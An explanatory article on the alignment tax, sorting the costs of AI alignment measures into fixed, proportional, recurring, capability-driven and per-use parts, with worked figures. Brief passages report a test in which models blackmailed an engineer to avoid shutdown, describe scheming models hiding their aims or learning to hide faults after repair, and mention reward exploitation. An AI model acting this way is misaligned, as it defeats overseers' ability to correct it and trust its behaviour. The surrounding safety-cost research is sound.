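# Fixed and proportional costs of AI alignment measures

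## What makes the cost of a safety measure fixed or proportional

An alignment measure is anything an AI developer does to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, beyond what the developer would do for capability alone. Writing training examples in which a model declines to deceive someone is an alignment measure, and so is testing a finished model for signs of sabotage. Such measures take money, computing time and staff. This extra cost is called the alignment tax, and it gives companies a reason to skip the measures. Part of the cost is fixed regardless of the model's size, and part grows with the size of the training run. A developer who knows how large each part is can estimate whether a measure that is affordable today will still be affordable on a model that costs a hundred times as much to train.

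### Where the money goes

Developers build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages, and they can add an alignment measure at any stage.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Many developers end this stage with a shorter phase on better-chosen text, called midtraining. An alignment measure at this stage changes the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added machine-written documents about AI systems behaving well, until these made up about 1% of all tokens. The resulting model chose the misaligned option in 6% of test scenarios for which the team had generated no documents, compared with 40% for a model trained without the additions.

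Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples, mostly conversations, that demonstrate the behaviour the developer wants. An alignment measure at this stage adds examples. *Teaching Claude Why*, from Claude's developer Anthropic (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), used 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice.

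In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL environment is a simulated setting with its tasks and automatic grader. An alignment measure might add environments in which users ask for harmful help and the model scores well by declining. Someone has to build each environment, and then the model has to run in it many times. These runs can use a lot of compute. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to make Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Generating the attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the energy in the training stages specific to the largest reasoning model.

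Testing runs alongside training and continues after it. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and Kutasov and colleagues report that the assessment found models that would blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. The costs of testing come from building the tests, running them and having people read the results. The last stage is use, when every answer takes some computing and a developer may add another program that checks each exchange for danger.

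Developers try many versions of each of these stages before settling on one, and the trials usually cost more than the final run. In the Olmo 3 project, trials and failed runs took 82% of the computing overall, and more than 91% in every stage after pretraining. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Its estimates for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax are 12% and 23%. Alignment measures also go through discarded versions, which should be counted in their cost.

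Computing for customers is another large expense. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on answering users. Spending has grown since then, and Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that computing cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

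### Five kinds of cost

A measure's cost share is its cost divided by the baseline budget, B, which is what the developer would spend on the same model without the measure. The share depends on what B includes. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024 and about $5 billion on research computing as a whole, so a $50 million measure would have had a cost share of 10% if B covered only the final runs and 1% if it covered all research computing.

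A *fixed cost*, written F, does not change when the training run gets larger. Typesetting a book, for example, costs the same whether the publisher prints a hundred copies or a hundred thousand. Anthropic's set of ethical-advice conversations also has a fixed cost. Claude drafted the users' dilemmas, revised them, answered them, and then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. The amount of work does not depend on how much computing went into pretraining. Better design can also shrink a fixed cost. Training on the set's 3 million tokens worked as well on the blackmail-type tests as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that imitated those tests directly.

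A *proportional cost* is a constant fraction *p* of the baseline budget *B*, or *pB*. If a developer keeps documents about well-behaved AIs at 1% of the training text, as Tice and colleagues did, the computing spent on those documents grows with the run. Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a standard AI chip, so the documents accounted for roughly 200 hours, or a few hundred dollars at ordinary rental prices. On a run a million times as expensive, the same 1% would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

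A *recurring cost* does not depend on the size of a run, but the developer incurs it again with each model generation. A yearly roadworthiness test, for example, has the same fee for a hatchback and a limousine. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a likely AI example. Automated researchers using Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours they tried more than 50 fixes and brought the model's alignment scores close to those of the released version. The next model will presumably have faults of its own, which will require a new search for fixes.

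A *capability-driven cost* rises because the model can do harder things, regardless of how much computing its training took. Similarly, a teacher can mark a spelling test in a minute, while an expert needs days to mark a doctoral thesis, however much the student's schooling cost. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers need AI assistance to evaluate it, and building the tools for that takes effort. Anthropic ran into a milder case. Its training against harmful behaviour consisted almost entirely of chat, which was enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once models began to use tools and act on their own. Part of the remedy took little work, since Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of tools to existing chat environments, with more varied instructions, already helped. A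 capability-driven cost need not be large at every step, but developers have little warning of which step will take a lot of work.

Finally, there are *costs incurred at each use*, which continue after training for as long as customers use the model. Anthropic's safety classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, originally added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company cut this to about 1%. A check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing, now screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Classifiers are a borderline case of an alignment measure because they screen a model's outputs without changing its aims, but their costs recur in the same way.

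### Why the kind matters

Suppose a developer is considering two safety measures for a model with a $100 million training run. One is a dataset that costs $10 million to build and that the developer can reuse for any later model. The other adds 10% to the training compute, which also costs $10 million on this run. The table shows what each measure costs at other training budgets, with the share of the budget in brackets.

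| Baseline budget | Dataset | 10% more training compute |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million (100%) | $1 million (10%) |
| $100 million | $10 million (10%) | $10 million (10%) |
| $1 billion | $10 million (1%) | $100 million (10%) |
| $10 billion | $10 million (0.1%) | $1 billion (10%) |

On the $10 billion run, the dataset adds almost nothing to the total cost, while the extra compute adds $1 billion. For a university group or a small company, as in the top row, the dataset doubles the price of the model, so the proportional measure is cheaper.

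Many measures have both parts. An RL environment takes a fixed effort to build and then uses computing every time a model trains in it. If the fixed part is F and the running part is a fraction p of the budget, the total is F + pB, and the cost share is

(F + pB) / B = F/B + p.

As B grows, F/B shrinks towards zero while p stays the same. The fixed and proportional parts are equal when B = F/p, which in the example is $10 million divided by 0.1, or $100 million. Above that point the proportional part is larger, and on very large runs it makes up nearly all of the cost, so halving p saves far more than halving F.

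Some alignment measures may take up a smaller share of larger budgets. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* roughly estimates that making InstructGPT, OpenAI's early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. It judges that most of the work would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. If the larger model also cost ten times as much to develop, the share would fall to between 0.5% and 2%. But the essay adds that companies tend to put bigger teams on aligning bigger models, because more is at stake. A developer's alignment spending can therefore remain a steady share of its budget even when the measure itself would allow that share to fall.

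### Fixed in relation to what?

A cost is fixed or proportional only relative to a particular quantity, such as the size of the training run, the number of runs, the capability of the model or the amount of use. The same cost can be fixed relative to one of these and proportional to another. The 60-hour repair of Claude Opus 4.8 is fixed relative to the size of the run but proportional to the number of model generations. The cost of building a safety classifier is fixed relative to use, while the cost of running it rises with every question that customers ask. Neither classifier cost depends directly on how much the developer spent on training the model.

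Often nobody yet knows whether a measure's cost is fixed or proportional. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* are a proportional cost if they must make up a certain percentage of the training data, and a fixed cost if a model needs a certain number of them. Tice and colleagues list this as an open question, though they have a suggestive result. When they spread the documents through the whole of training, the model chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time after fine-tuning. When they inserted about a tenth as many, some 500 million tokens, at the very end, the figure was 15.2%. But every model in the comparison had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so the result doesn't show how the amount needed changes with model size. Their base models trained on about 550 billion tokens. A model trained on a hundred times as many would need 550 billion tokens of alignment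 documents if the requirement is 1%, but 500 million might still be enough if only the number of documents matters.

A safety measure whose cost is proportional to one stage of training can take a growing share of the total budget if that stage grows faster than the rest. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) worked out how best to divide computing between pretraining and RL, and its results suggest that RL should get a larger share as the total grows. A measure that adds 10% to the RL stage costs 0.5% of the total budget if RL is 5% of that budget, but 3% if later models put 30% of their budget into RL.

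### Deciding before the cost is known

These distinctions matter most for measures against scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers, for instance by behaving well in training to keep those aims. With an ordinary fault, a developer can train the model, find the problem in testing and then pay to fix it. Scheming makes that sequence unreliable. OpenAI warns in its work on detecting scheming that if bad behaviour disappears after a repair, the model may only have learned to hide it better.

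This is a reason to act earlier, before the model has a hidden aim to protect. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which already leans towards good behaviour when fine-tuning begins may be less likely to pick up a bad aim and protect it, though they have not tested this. But a developer must commit to a change in pretraining before the most expensive single run in the project, and a mistake may mean repeating that run.

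The available evidence comes from a few small experiments. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training can override what a model learned from alignment documents in midtraining, which hints that protection might add costs at later stages too. Most of its conditions were run only once because further runs would have taken too much time and computing. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses cost directly and includes a preregistered pilot study of how much training it takes to correct four kinds of risky behaviour in models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. The pilot covers a single family of models and adds small corrections to models that are already pretrained, so it doesn't measure what a change to pretraining would cost.

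If a developer tries a measure once, on a $100 million run, and it adds $10 million, the developer knows its cost only at that size. Both measures in the table fit that result. The developer needs at least one more trial, at a different size, to begin to tell whether the measure will add $10 million or $1 billion to a $10 billion run.

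## Choosing a definition of the alignment tax that counts both kinds of cost

Before measuring the alignment tax, a developer has to decide which costs to count. Suppose a company spends $10 million on alignment data, and the finished model scores as well on standard tests as it did before. Some researchers would put the tax at $10 million and others at zero, and published definitions support both answers. The broadest definition, in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *alignment tax*, is the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. This covers every kind of cost but provides no method for adding up money, delays and lost test scores.

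### A share that falls to zero

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a target for the tax in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. He wants alignment methods to be competitive, meaning that an aligned system should be as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. Additional engineering, data and computing count against a method, and so do limits on which techniques a developer may use. He would call a method a success if the fraction of resources going to alignment research and run-time overhead (extra computing whenever the model is in use) approaches zero as AI systems become more powerful. He describes such additional costs as sublinear.

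If the baseline budget stands in for power, this criterion is a condition on the cost share. As the budget grows, a measure's cost share approaches its proportional part, p. A fixed cost of any size therefore meets the criterion, but even a small proportional cost does not. Other costs grow, but more slowly than the budget. If a measure's cost rises from $10 million to $100 million while the budget rises from $100 million to $10 billion, its share falls from 10% to 1%. The measure meets the criterion if that pattern continues, even though the developer pays ten times as much.

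Whether a measure passes Christiano's test doesn't depend on whether developers can afford it. A measure that always adds 0.1% to the budget fails, although any developer could pay for it, while a dataset with a one-time cost of $500 billion would pass. Christiano chose a strict standard because he thinks people can tell fairly easily whether a method is plausibly competitive, but can't predict how expensive an uncompetitive one would be. With a looser standard, they could too easily persuade themselves that the cost will probably be fine.

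In an online exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, Christiano at first asked for even more. He wanted a general recipe for turning the products of an AI research programme, such as its hardware, model designs and training algorithms, into an aligned system that could compete with the programme's own. The recipe was to need only O(1) work, meaning an amount that stays below some constant however large the problem becomes. Alignment would then be a fixed cost. Dai asked what the work was supposed to be constant in relation to, and thought it obvious that no such recipe existed. Christiano answered that O(1) had been too strong, and that the extra effort should ideally be sublinear in the effort invested in the programme. He guessed that sublinear overhead is achievable, but also found linear overhead, a proportional cost, quite plausible.

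Dai also objected that low-cost alignment methods may not combine. Suppose developers can align any system built with technique A at low cost, and any system built with technique B, but neither alignment method works on a stronger system that uses both techniques. Dai concluded that a claim about sublinear cost only makes sense if it treats all the world's AI research as one programme. Christiano planned to deal with A, then B, then the two together, giving priority to the combinations that developers seemed likely to use. He expected that solutions for the parts would often lead to a solution for the whole, but accepted that some combinations would create new problems.

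This could take a lot of work, because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of techniques. Ten techniques form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so if the same fraction of pairs always needed a repair, doubling the number of techniques would roughly quadruple the repairs. Anthropic ran into a mild case of this when it gave tools to models whose alignment training had mostly consisted of chat.

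Christiano also asks for methods to be scalable, which means that they keep working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. For example, a reward function (the rule that scores a model's behaviour in reinforcement learning) may only roughly capture what its designers want. A weak model may still behave acceptably under it, but a sophisticated one is likely to exploit the gaps, and then someone has to write a better function. Christiano argues that without scalable methods, developers must keep investing in alignment research to keep up. He would accept this if the investment stayed small relative to spending on capabilities, but he thinks it is easy to be too optimistic about that in advance. A cost that looks fixed for one model may therefore recur as models become more powerful.

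### Performance, cost and time

Christiano's fraction leaves out delay, which can matter more than money. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguished three ways an aligned system can keep up with or fall behind its rivals. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or operate, and date-competitive if developers can create it about as early. He searched the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and found that people who called a system competitive usually meant its performance, but sometimes meant its cost or both.

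Which of the three matters most depends on the kind of competition. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, once an AI system reaches a certain level, it rapidly becomes better and cheaper, and its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. In another scenario, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades. A delay of 100 days then hardly matters, and the designs with the best combination of price and performance win.

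Kokotajlo grouped the costs of building and operating a model together, but a cost estimate has to separate them. Suppose one measure adds $100 million to the cost of building a model, and another adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of every answer. The second is cheaper until the model has given 100 billion answers, so which measure is more cost-competitive depends on how much people will use the model.

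Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax along similar lines in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is any ability the model loses through alignment. Development taxes are the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate its answers. Most fixed costs are development taxes. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

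Developers can sometimes shorten the wait by spending on development. Leike lists seven steps that OpenAI and its competitors followed in sequence, from collecting prompts to having people evaluate the result, and each usually needed some debugging. For GPT-3, this took about nine months. By the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse much of its data and code. But he warns against extrapolating, since at some point the same techniques will stop working on more capable models.

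### Turning lost performance into computing costs

A developer can't add a loss of two points on a maths test to a bill of $10 million. Leike therefore measures the lost performance by how much more computing the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to regain it. If the model needs T% more, the performance tax is T%.

One way to improve a model's performance at the time of use is to have it attempt a task several times and keep the best attempt. If the aligned model needs the best of two attempts (best-of-2) at every task to match a single attempt by the unaligned model, it uses twice as much computing, so the tax is 100%.

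In Leike's second example, the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and he calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. The correct figure is 30%. Out of 100 tasks, 90 take one attempt each and 10 take four, which makes 130 attempts instead of 100. Leike counted all four attempts at the harder tasks as extra, although the unaligned model also needs one of them. In general, if a fraction q of tasks needs n attempts each, the tax is

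q × (n − 1),

or 0.1 × 3 = 30% in this example.

The formula assumes every task takes the same amount of computing. If each harder task takes ten times as much as an ordinary one, the 100 tasks originally used 90 + 100 = 190 units, and three more attempts at each harder task add 300, making the tax about 158%. Developers should therefore weight tasks by the computing they use. They also need a way to pick out the best attempt, which is easy for a program that comes with tests and harder for a piece of advice. More attempts won't help with a task at which the aligned model never succeeds.

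Even a moderate performance tax can be expensive for a large company. Anthropic spent an estimated $2.7 billion on computing to answer users in 2025, so a 30% tax on all of it would have cost about $810 million. That cost would have grown with the number of users, regardless of how much the company spent on training.

### When the tax is only a test score

Machine-learning papers mostly use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" to mean only the drop in a model's scores. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this effect to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The Anthropic team wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant and placed it before the user's text. They then tested whether models with the prompt could still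 write working Python programs. Small models did worse than before, while large ones did about as well, so the team concluded that the tax on large models was negligible.

The prompt also filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens these models could take in at once, and a model had to process it again in every new conversation. The team found that they could train its effect into the model instead, which replaces a cost at each use with a training cost for each model. They also described human feedback as potentially costly. The tax they measured included none of these costs.

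The narrow meaning has since become standard. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that a model loses through fine-tuning on safety data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, give it as a formula:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training.

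The formula has no term for datasets, tools, staff or training compute, so researchers can lower the tax by spending more on them. Leike recalls that OpenAI mostly removed InstructGPT's losses by mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning. When Sun, Zhang and their colleagues tried a similar remedy, adding general data to the safety data, training time rose from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes. Their own method, which removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with a sample of general abilities, took 2 hours 56 minutes. On a test of following instructions, it reduced one model's loss from 7.0 points to 1.3, cutting the tax by more than four fifths, but training took 61% longer than with the safety data alone. The team recommends reporting training time and token counts as well.

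The amounts left out can be much larger. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a related method and conclude that it effectively eliminates the safety tax. They applied it to DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, in a run of 500 training steps on 1,024 AI chips, with OpenAI's GPT-4o grading the answers. Their measure of the tax leaves out the cost of the chips and the grader. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

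Counting only the cost of training would be no better. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. One dataset included short, fixed reasoning before each refusal, and the other included long reasoning. Training on eight chips took about 10 minutes with the short reasoning and 15 minutes with the long, a difference of a few dollars at most. But average accuracy on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with the short reasoning, and only to 56.3% with the long.

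However, the two datasets didn't make the model equally safe. The original model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the test questions. The short-reasoning dataset cut this to 0.8% and the long-reasoning dataset to 30.8%. Part of the difference in accuracy may result from making one version safer than the other, so a fair comparison would first bring both to the same level of safety.

The choice of tests can determine whether a model shows an alignment tax. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports scores on five tests for four models after a safety fine-tune. Scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by 9 to 14 points, while MMLU scores fell for three of the four models. For Gemma 2, a small model from Google, the average over all five tests rose by 0.7 points, but the average without TruthfulQA fell by 1.4. A test of truthfulness arguably measures alignment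 itself, in which case a gain on it shouldn't offset a loss of ability.

Some recent work defines the tax more broadly. Tice and colleagues measure the safety tax by how hard a technique is to implement as well as by the capabilities lost, and argue that adding documents to existing pretraining data does well on both measures. This definition is closer to what a developer needs to know, but difficulty of implementation doesn't measure financial cost, because a technique can be simple to add and still need a lot of computing.

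### Can the tax be negative?

Alignment training sometimes makes a model more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* urges researchers to look for measures that do this, because companies would adopt them out of self-interest. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. All the major AI companies adopted RLHF, probably because it made their products better.

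The effect of alignment training seems to depend on model size. The essay quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which the training improved large models but worsened those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Together with the results of Askell and colleagues, this suggests that a trial on a small model can show a loss that a large model would not have. Leike adds that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. He notes that this comparison doesn't account for content restrictions, which may make a model less useful.

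Readers of the essay objected that the gain depends on which model the aligned model is compared with. A company with no interest in safety would still train its model to be helpful, without the refusals, rather than sell a raw pretrained model. One commenter expected that asking raters to reward only helpfulness would, if anything, improve capabilities, and that refusing requests would be a cost whenever the model is in use. The essay's authors replied that RLHF changes far more than refusals. It does, but much of the change is helpfulness training that any company would pay for, so it belongs in the baseline budget. Only what the developer does beyond that is an alignment measure.

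Another commenter pointed out that a measure can improve a model and still be a tax, if the same money would have bought a larger improvement elsewhere. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on an alignment measure, and the model improves as much as it would have with $4 million of additional training compute. The tax is then $6 million. If the same improvement would otherwise have cost $12 million, the tax is negative $2 million.

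A negative tax on today's models may also be weak evidence about the tax on future ones. Alignment work could make AI more useful on average even if a safe version of a very powerful system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The essay accepts this point.

### A definition for cost estimates

The table shows which costs each definition includes.

| Definition | Building the measure | Extra training compute | Lost performance | Cost at each use | Delay |
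|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leike | Yes | Yes | Yes, as computing | Where it makes up for lost performance | Yes |
| Test scores only | No | No | Yes | No | No |

For a cost estimate, the most useful definition combines the range of costs Kokotajlo counts with Leike's conversion of lost performance into a cost. The alignment tax of a measure is the extra amount a developer pays to reach a stated level of alignment, compared with the cost of an equally capable model built without regard to alignment. It includes data, tools, staff, discarded versions, training compute and the costs of each use. If the measure makes the model less capable, the developer adds the cost of the cheapest way to regain the lost performance, whether through more training or more computing per answer. If it makes the model more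 capable, the developer subtracts what the same gain would have cost by other means. Delay is easiest to report in days, with an estimate of lost revenue where the developer has one.

The cost of general alignment research should be counted separately. Christiano includes it in his fraction, which describes AI development as a whole. Leike argues that developers shouldn't count the search for a permanent solution as a cost of today's models, which don't need one. Leike's rule is better for estimating the cost of a single measure, because otherwise the result would depend on how a company happened to divide its research budget among its products.

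The estimate should also list fixed costs, proportional costs and costs at each use separately, because a single total doesn't show how the tax will grow. Suppose a measure needs $6 million of data, tools and staff time, 1% more training compute, and 5% more compute at each use to make up for lost performance. For a model that costs $100 million to train and $40 million to run over its lifetime, the tax is $6 million + $1 million + $2 million = $9 million, or 9% of the training budget. If training and use both grow a hundredfold, the tax is $6 million + $100 million + $200 million = $306 million, or about 3% of the training budget. The share falls by two thirds but will never fall below 3%, so the measure fails Christiano's criterion. If the developer measured the tax only as a drop in test scores, it could be the same few points for both models.

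## Listing and sorting the costs of one measure

A developer can sort the costs of an alignment measure before trying it at several sizes. To do this, the developer describes the model it would build without the measure, lists everything the measure uses up, and answers a few questions about each item. The resulting estimate is rough, but it shows which items are worth measuring carefully.

### The procedure

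The developer first describes the baseline model and lists what the baseline budget covers. The baseline model should be the product the company would release if it had no interest in alignment.

The next step is to list the inputs. Most measures use staff time, human labels (ratings or sample answers), other data, RL environments, training compute and testing, and many delay the release. Each item includes what the team used on versions it threw away. The list also includes the use of chips the company already owns, because they can't do other work during alignment runs.

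The developer then asks what each item would cost if the training run were ten times larger. A fixed cost would stay the same, and a proportional cost would be ten times as high. To separate one-time costs from recurring ones, the developer asks what each item would cost over ten model generations. Finally, the developer imagines a much more capable model trained with the same compute. An item that would cost more for this model is capability-driven. Costs incurred at each use go on a separate line.

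Some items, such as RL environments, have to be split into building and running before the questions make sense.

"Ten times larger" also needs a definition. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a run can grow tenfold because the model has ten times as many parameters or because it is trained on ten times as much text. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples takes ten times as much compute in the first case and no more in the second. If parameters and text each grow by a factor of about 3.2, fine-tuning takes about 3.2 times as much compute, so its cost is neither fixed nor proportional to the compute for the training run.

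### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a convenient historical example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes much of what went into it. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which often continued a text instead of doing what the user asked. The company hired about 40 contractors as labellers, after testing how well candidates recognised sensitive content. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on the labellers' sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which the labellers had also written.

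The labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. The reinforcement learning stage needed no new human labels because the reward model scored InstructGPT's answers to about 31,000 customer prompts.

OpenAI measured the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. The table sorts the main inputs, with raw GPT-3 as the baseline. Its last three columns are judgements rather than measurements.

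| Input | What OpenAI used | Run ten times larger | Ten generations | Much more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and software | Researchers, training code, a labelling interface | About the same | Software mostly reusable, staff needed again | More, if old methods fail |
| Labels | About 40 contractors, 13,000 prompts with sample answers, 33,000 with rankings | About the same | Partly reusable | More, as answers get harder to judge |
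| Training compute | 64.9 petaflop/s-days | Up to ten times as much | Needed each time | More, if answers get longer |
| Testing | Ratings by labellers, public test sets | About the same | Needed each time | More, as tests get harder to write |
| Delay | Nine months at first, later three | About the same | About three months each time | Unknown |

Some of these costs depended on design choices. Ouyang and colleagues trained one reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model would have needed far more compute, and training at that size tended to be unstable. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons, although labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Having three contractors label each comparison would have roughly tripled the labelling part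 of the fixed cost without changing the proportional cost.

Compute for the final runs was a small part of the project's total cost. The runs used about 1.8% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, while Leike roughly guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the whole project cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. If an operation cost the same in the final runs as in pretraining, and pretraining were GPT-3's only development cost, the final runs would account for about a third of Leike's lower figure and less than a tenth of his upper one. The rest would be people, software and experiments, which fits his claim that most of the cost didn't depend on the size of the model.

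Sorting the costs into fixed and proportional changes the projection for a larger model. The range of 0.5–2% for a model that costs ten times as much treats all of Leike's 5–20% as fixed. But if the extra cost comes from ten times as many parameters, training compute still accounts for 1.8 percentage points. The other 3.2 to 18.2 points shrink to a tenth, so the total share falls to between 2.1% and 3.6%. At the low end, most of that share is compute.

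The delay splits similarly. Roughly six of the nine months that the work took for GPT-3 were a one-time delay, and the three that OpenAI still needed later recur with each model. Ten models would be delayed by 36 months in total, instead of 90 if all nine months recurred. This assumes that the same techniques keep working, but Leike expects them to fail eventually, so a developer should plan for at least one more long delay.

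### The growth of reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that making a model more aligned costs little compared with pretraining. For some years, published figures for post-training, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, looked similarly small. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists 5,000 GPU hours for post-training out of a total of 2.788 million. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, post-training cost $10,000 out of $5.6 million. But DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason partly from the outputs of the company's R1 models, and a figure this small can hardly include the cost of training those models.

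A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, over fifty times the earlier ratio. Post-training used more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts that DeepSeek had generated for tool-use tasks.

The most extreme published figure comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The rest went into Kimi K2.5, the open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that Cursor built on.

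| Model | Compute after the base model, relative to the base model |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct (2025) | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | more than 10% |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | about 570% |

These figures don't all count the same things. The Olmo 3 percentages, calculated from GPU hours measured by Morrison and colleagues, count a fine-tuning stage that both versions share as part of the base model. Cursor's figure includes further pretraining. Cursor also started from somebody else's model, and a company that pays for its own pretraining would probably divide its compute differently. Even so, a chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining.

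The two Olmo models show that the growth comes from longer reasoning. Both start from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, but post-training took nearly 14 times as many GPU hours for the Think version, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI limited InstructGPT's responses to 1,000 tokens, while a single attempt by Olmo's reasoning models could run to 32,768. The chips that updated the Think model also sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for new attempts. Morrison and colleagues expect attempts to get even longer as models learn to use tools.

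Post-training is still a small addition for a simple chat model, but no longer for a model that reasons or acts. Its share may not keep growing at every scale. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the best share of the budget to give reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, for a tiny model with 20 million parameters. For larger models, more reinforcement learning barely improved the chance of solving a problem in at least one of 16 attempts, and additional pretraining could help more.

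Most of this new compute goes toward improving capabilities. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tool use, programming with tools, and search, none of which is an alignment speciality, and then used their outputs to train V3.2. When the reinforcement learning stage grows to improve capabilities, the baseline budget grows, and a measure with a fixed cost takes a smaller share of it.

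If a measure has to remain a constant fraction of the reinforcement learning stage, its cost grows with that stage. Suppose that alignment tasks take 5% of post-training compute. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, they would add about 0.01% to the cost of pretraining. At a ratio of 10%, which V3.2 exceeded, they would add 0.5%, and if post-training used as much compute as pretraining, they would add 5%. The cost relative to pretraining would rise about five hundredfold from the first case to the last, even though the developer's policy stayed the same.

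Large post-training budgets also affect who can test alignment measures. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) says he thinks the most advanced complete post-training is rapidly moving out of reach for groups without a lot of funding, and compares the situation with pretraining in early 2023. These groups can still test a measure on a short run, but the result may not show what the measure would cost on a long one.

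### Training against scheming

In 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tested a measure against scheming. They trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) summarises the work.

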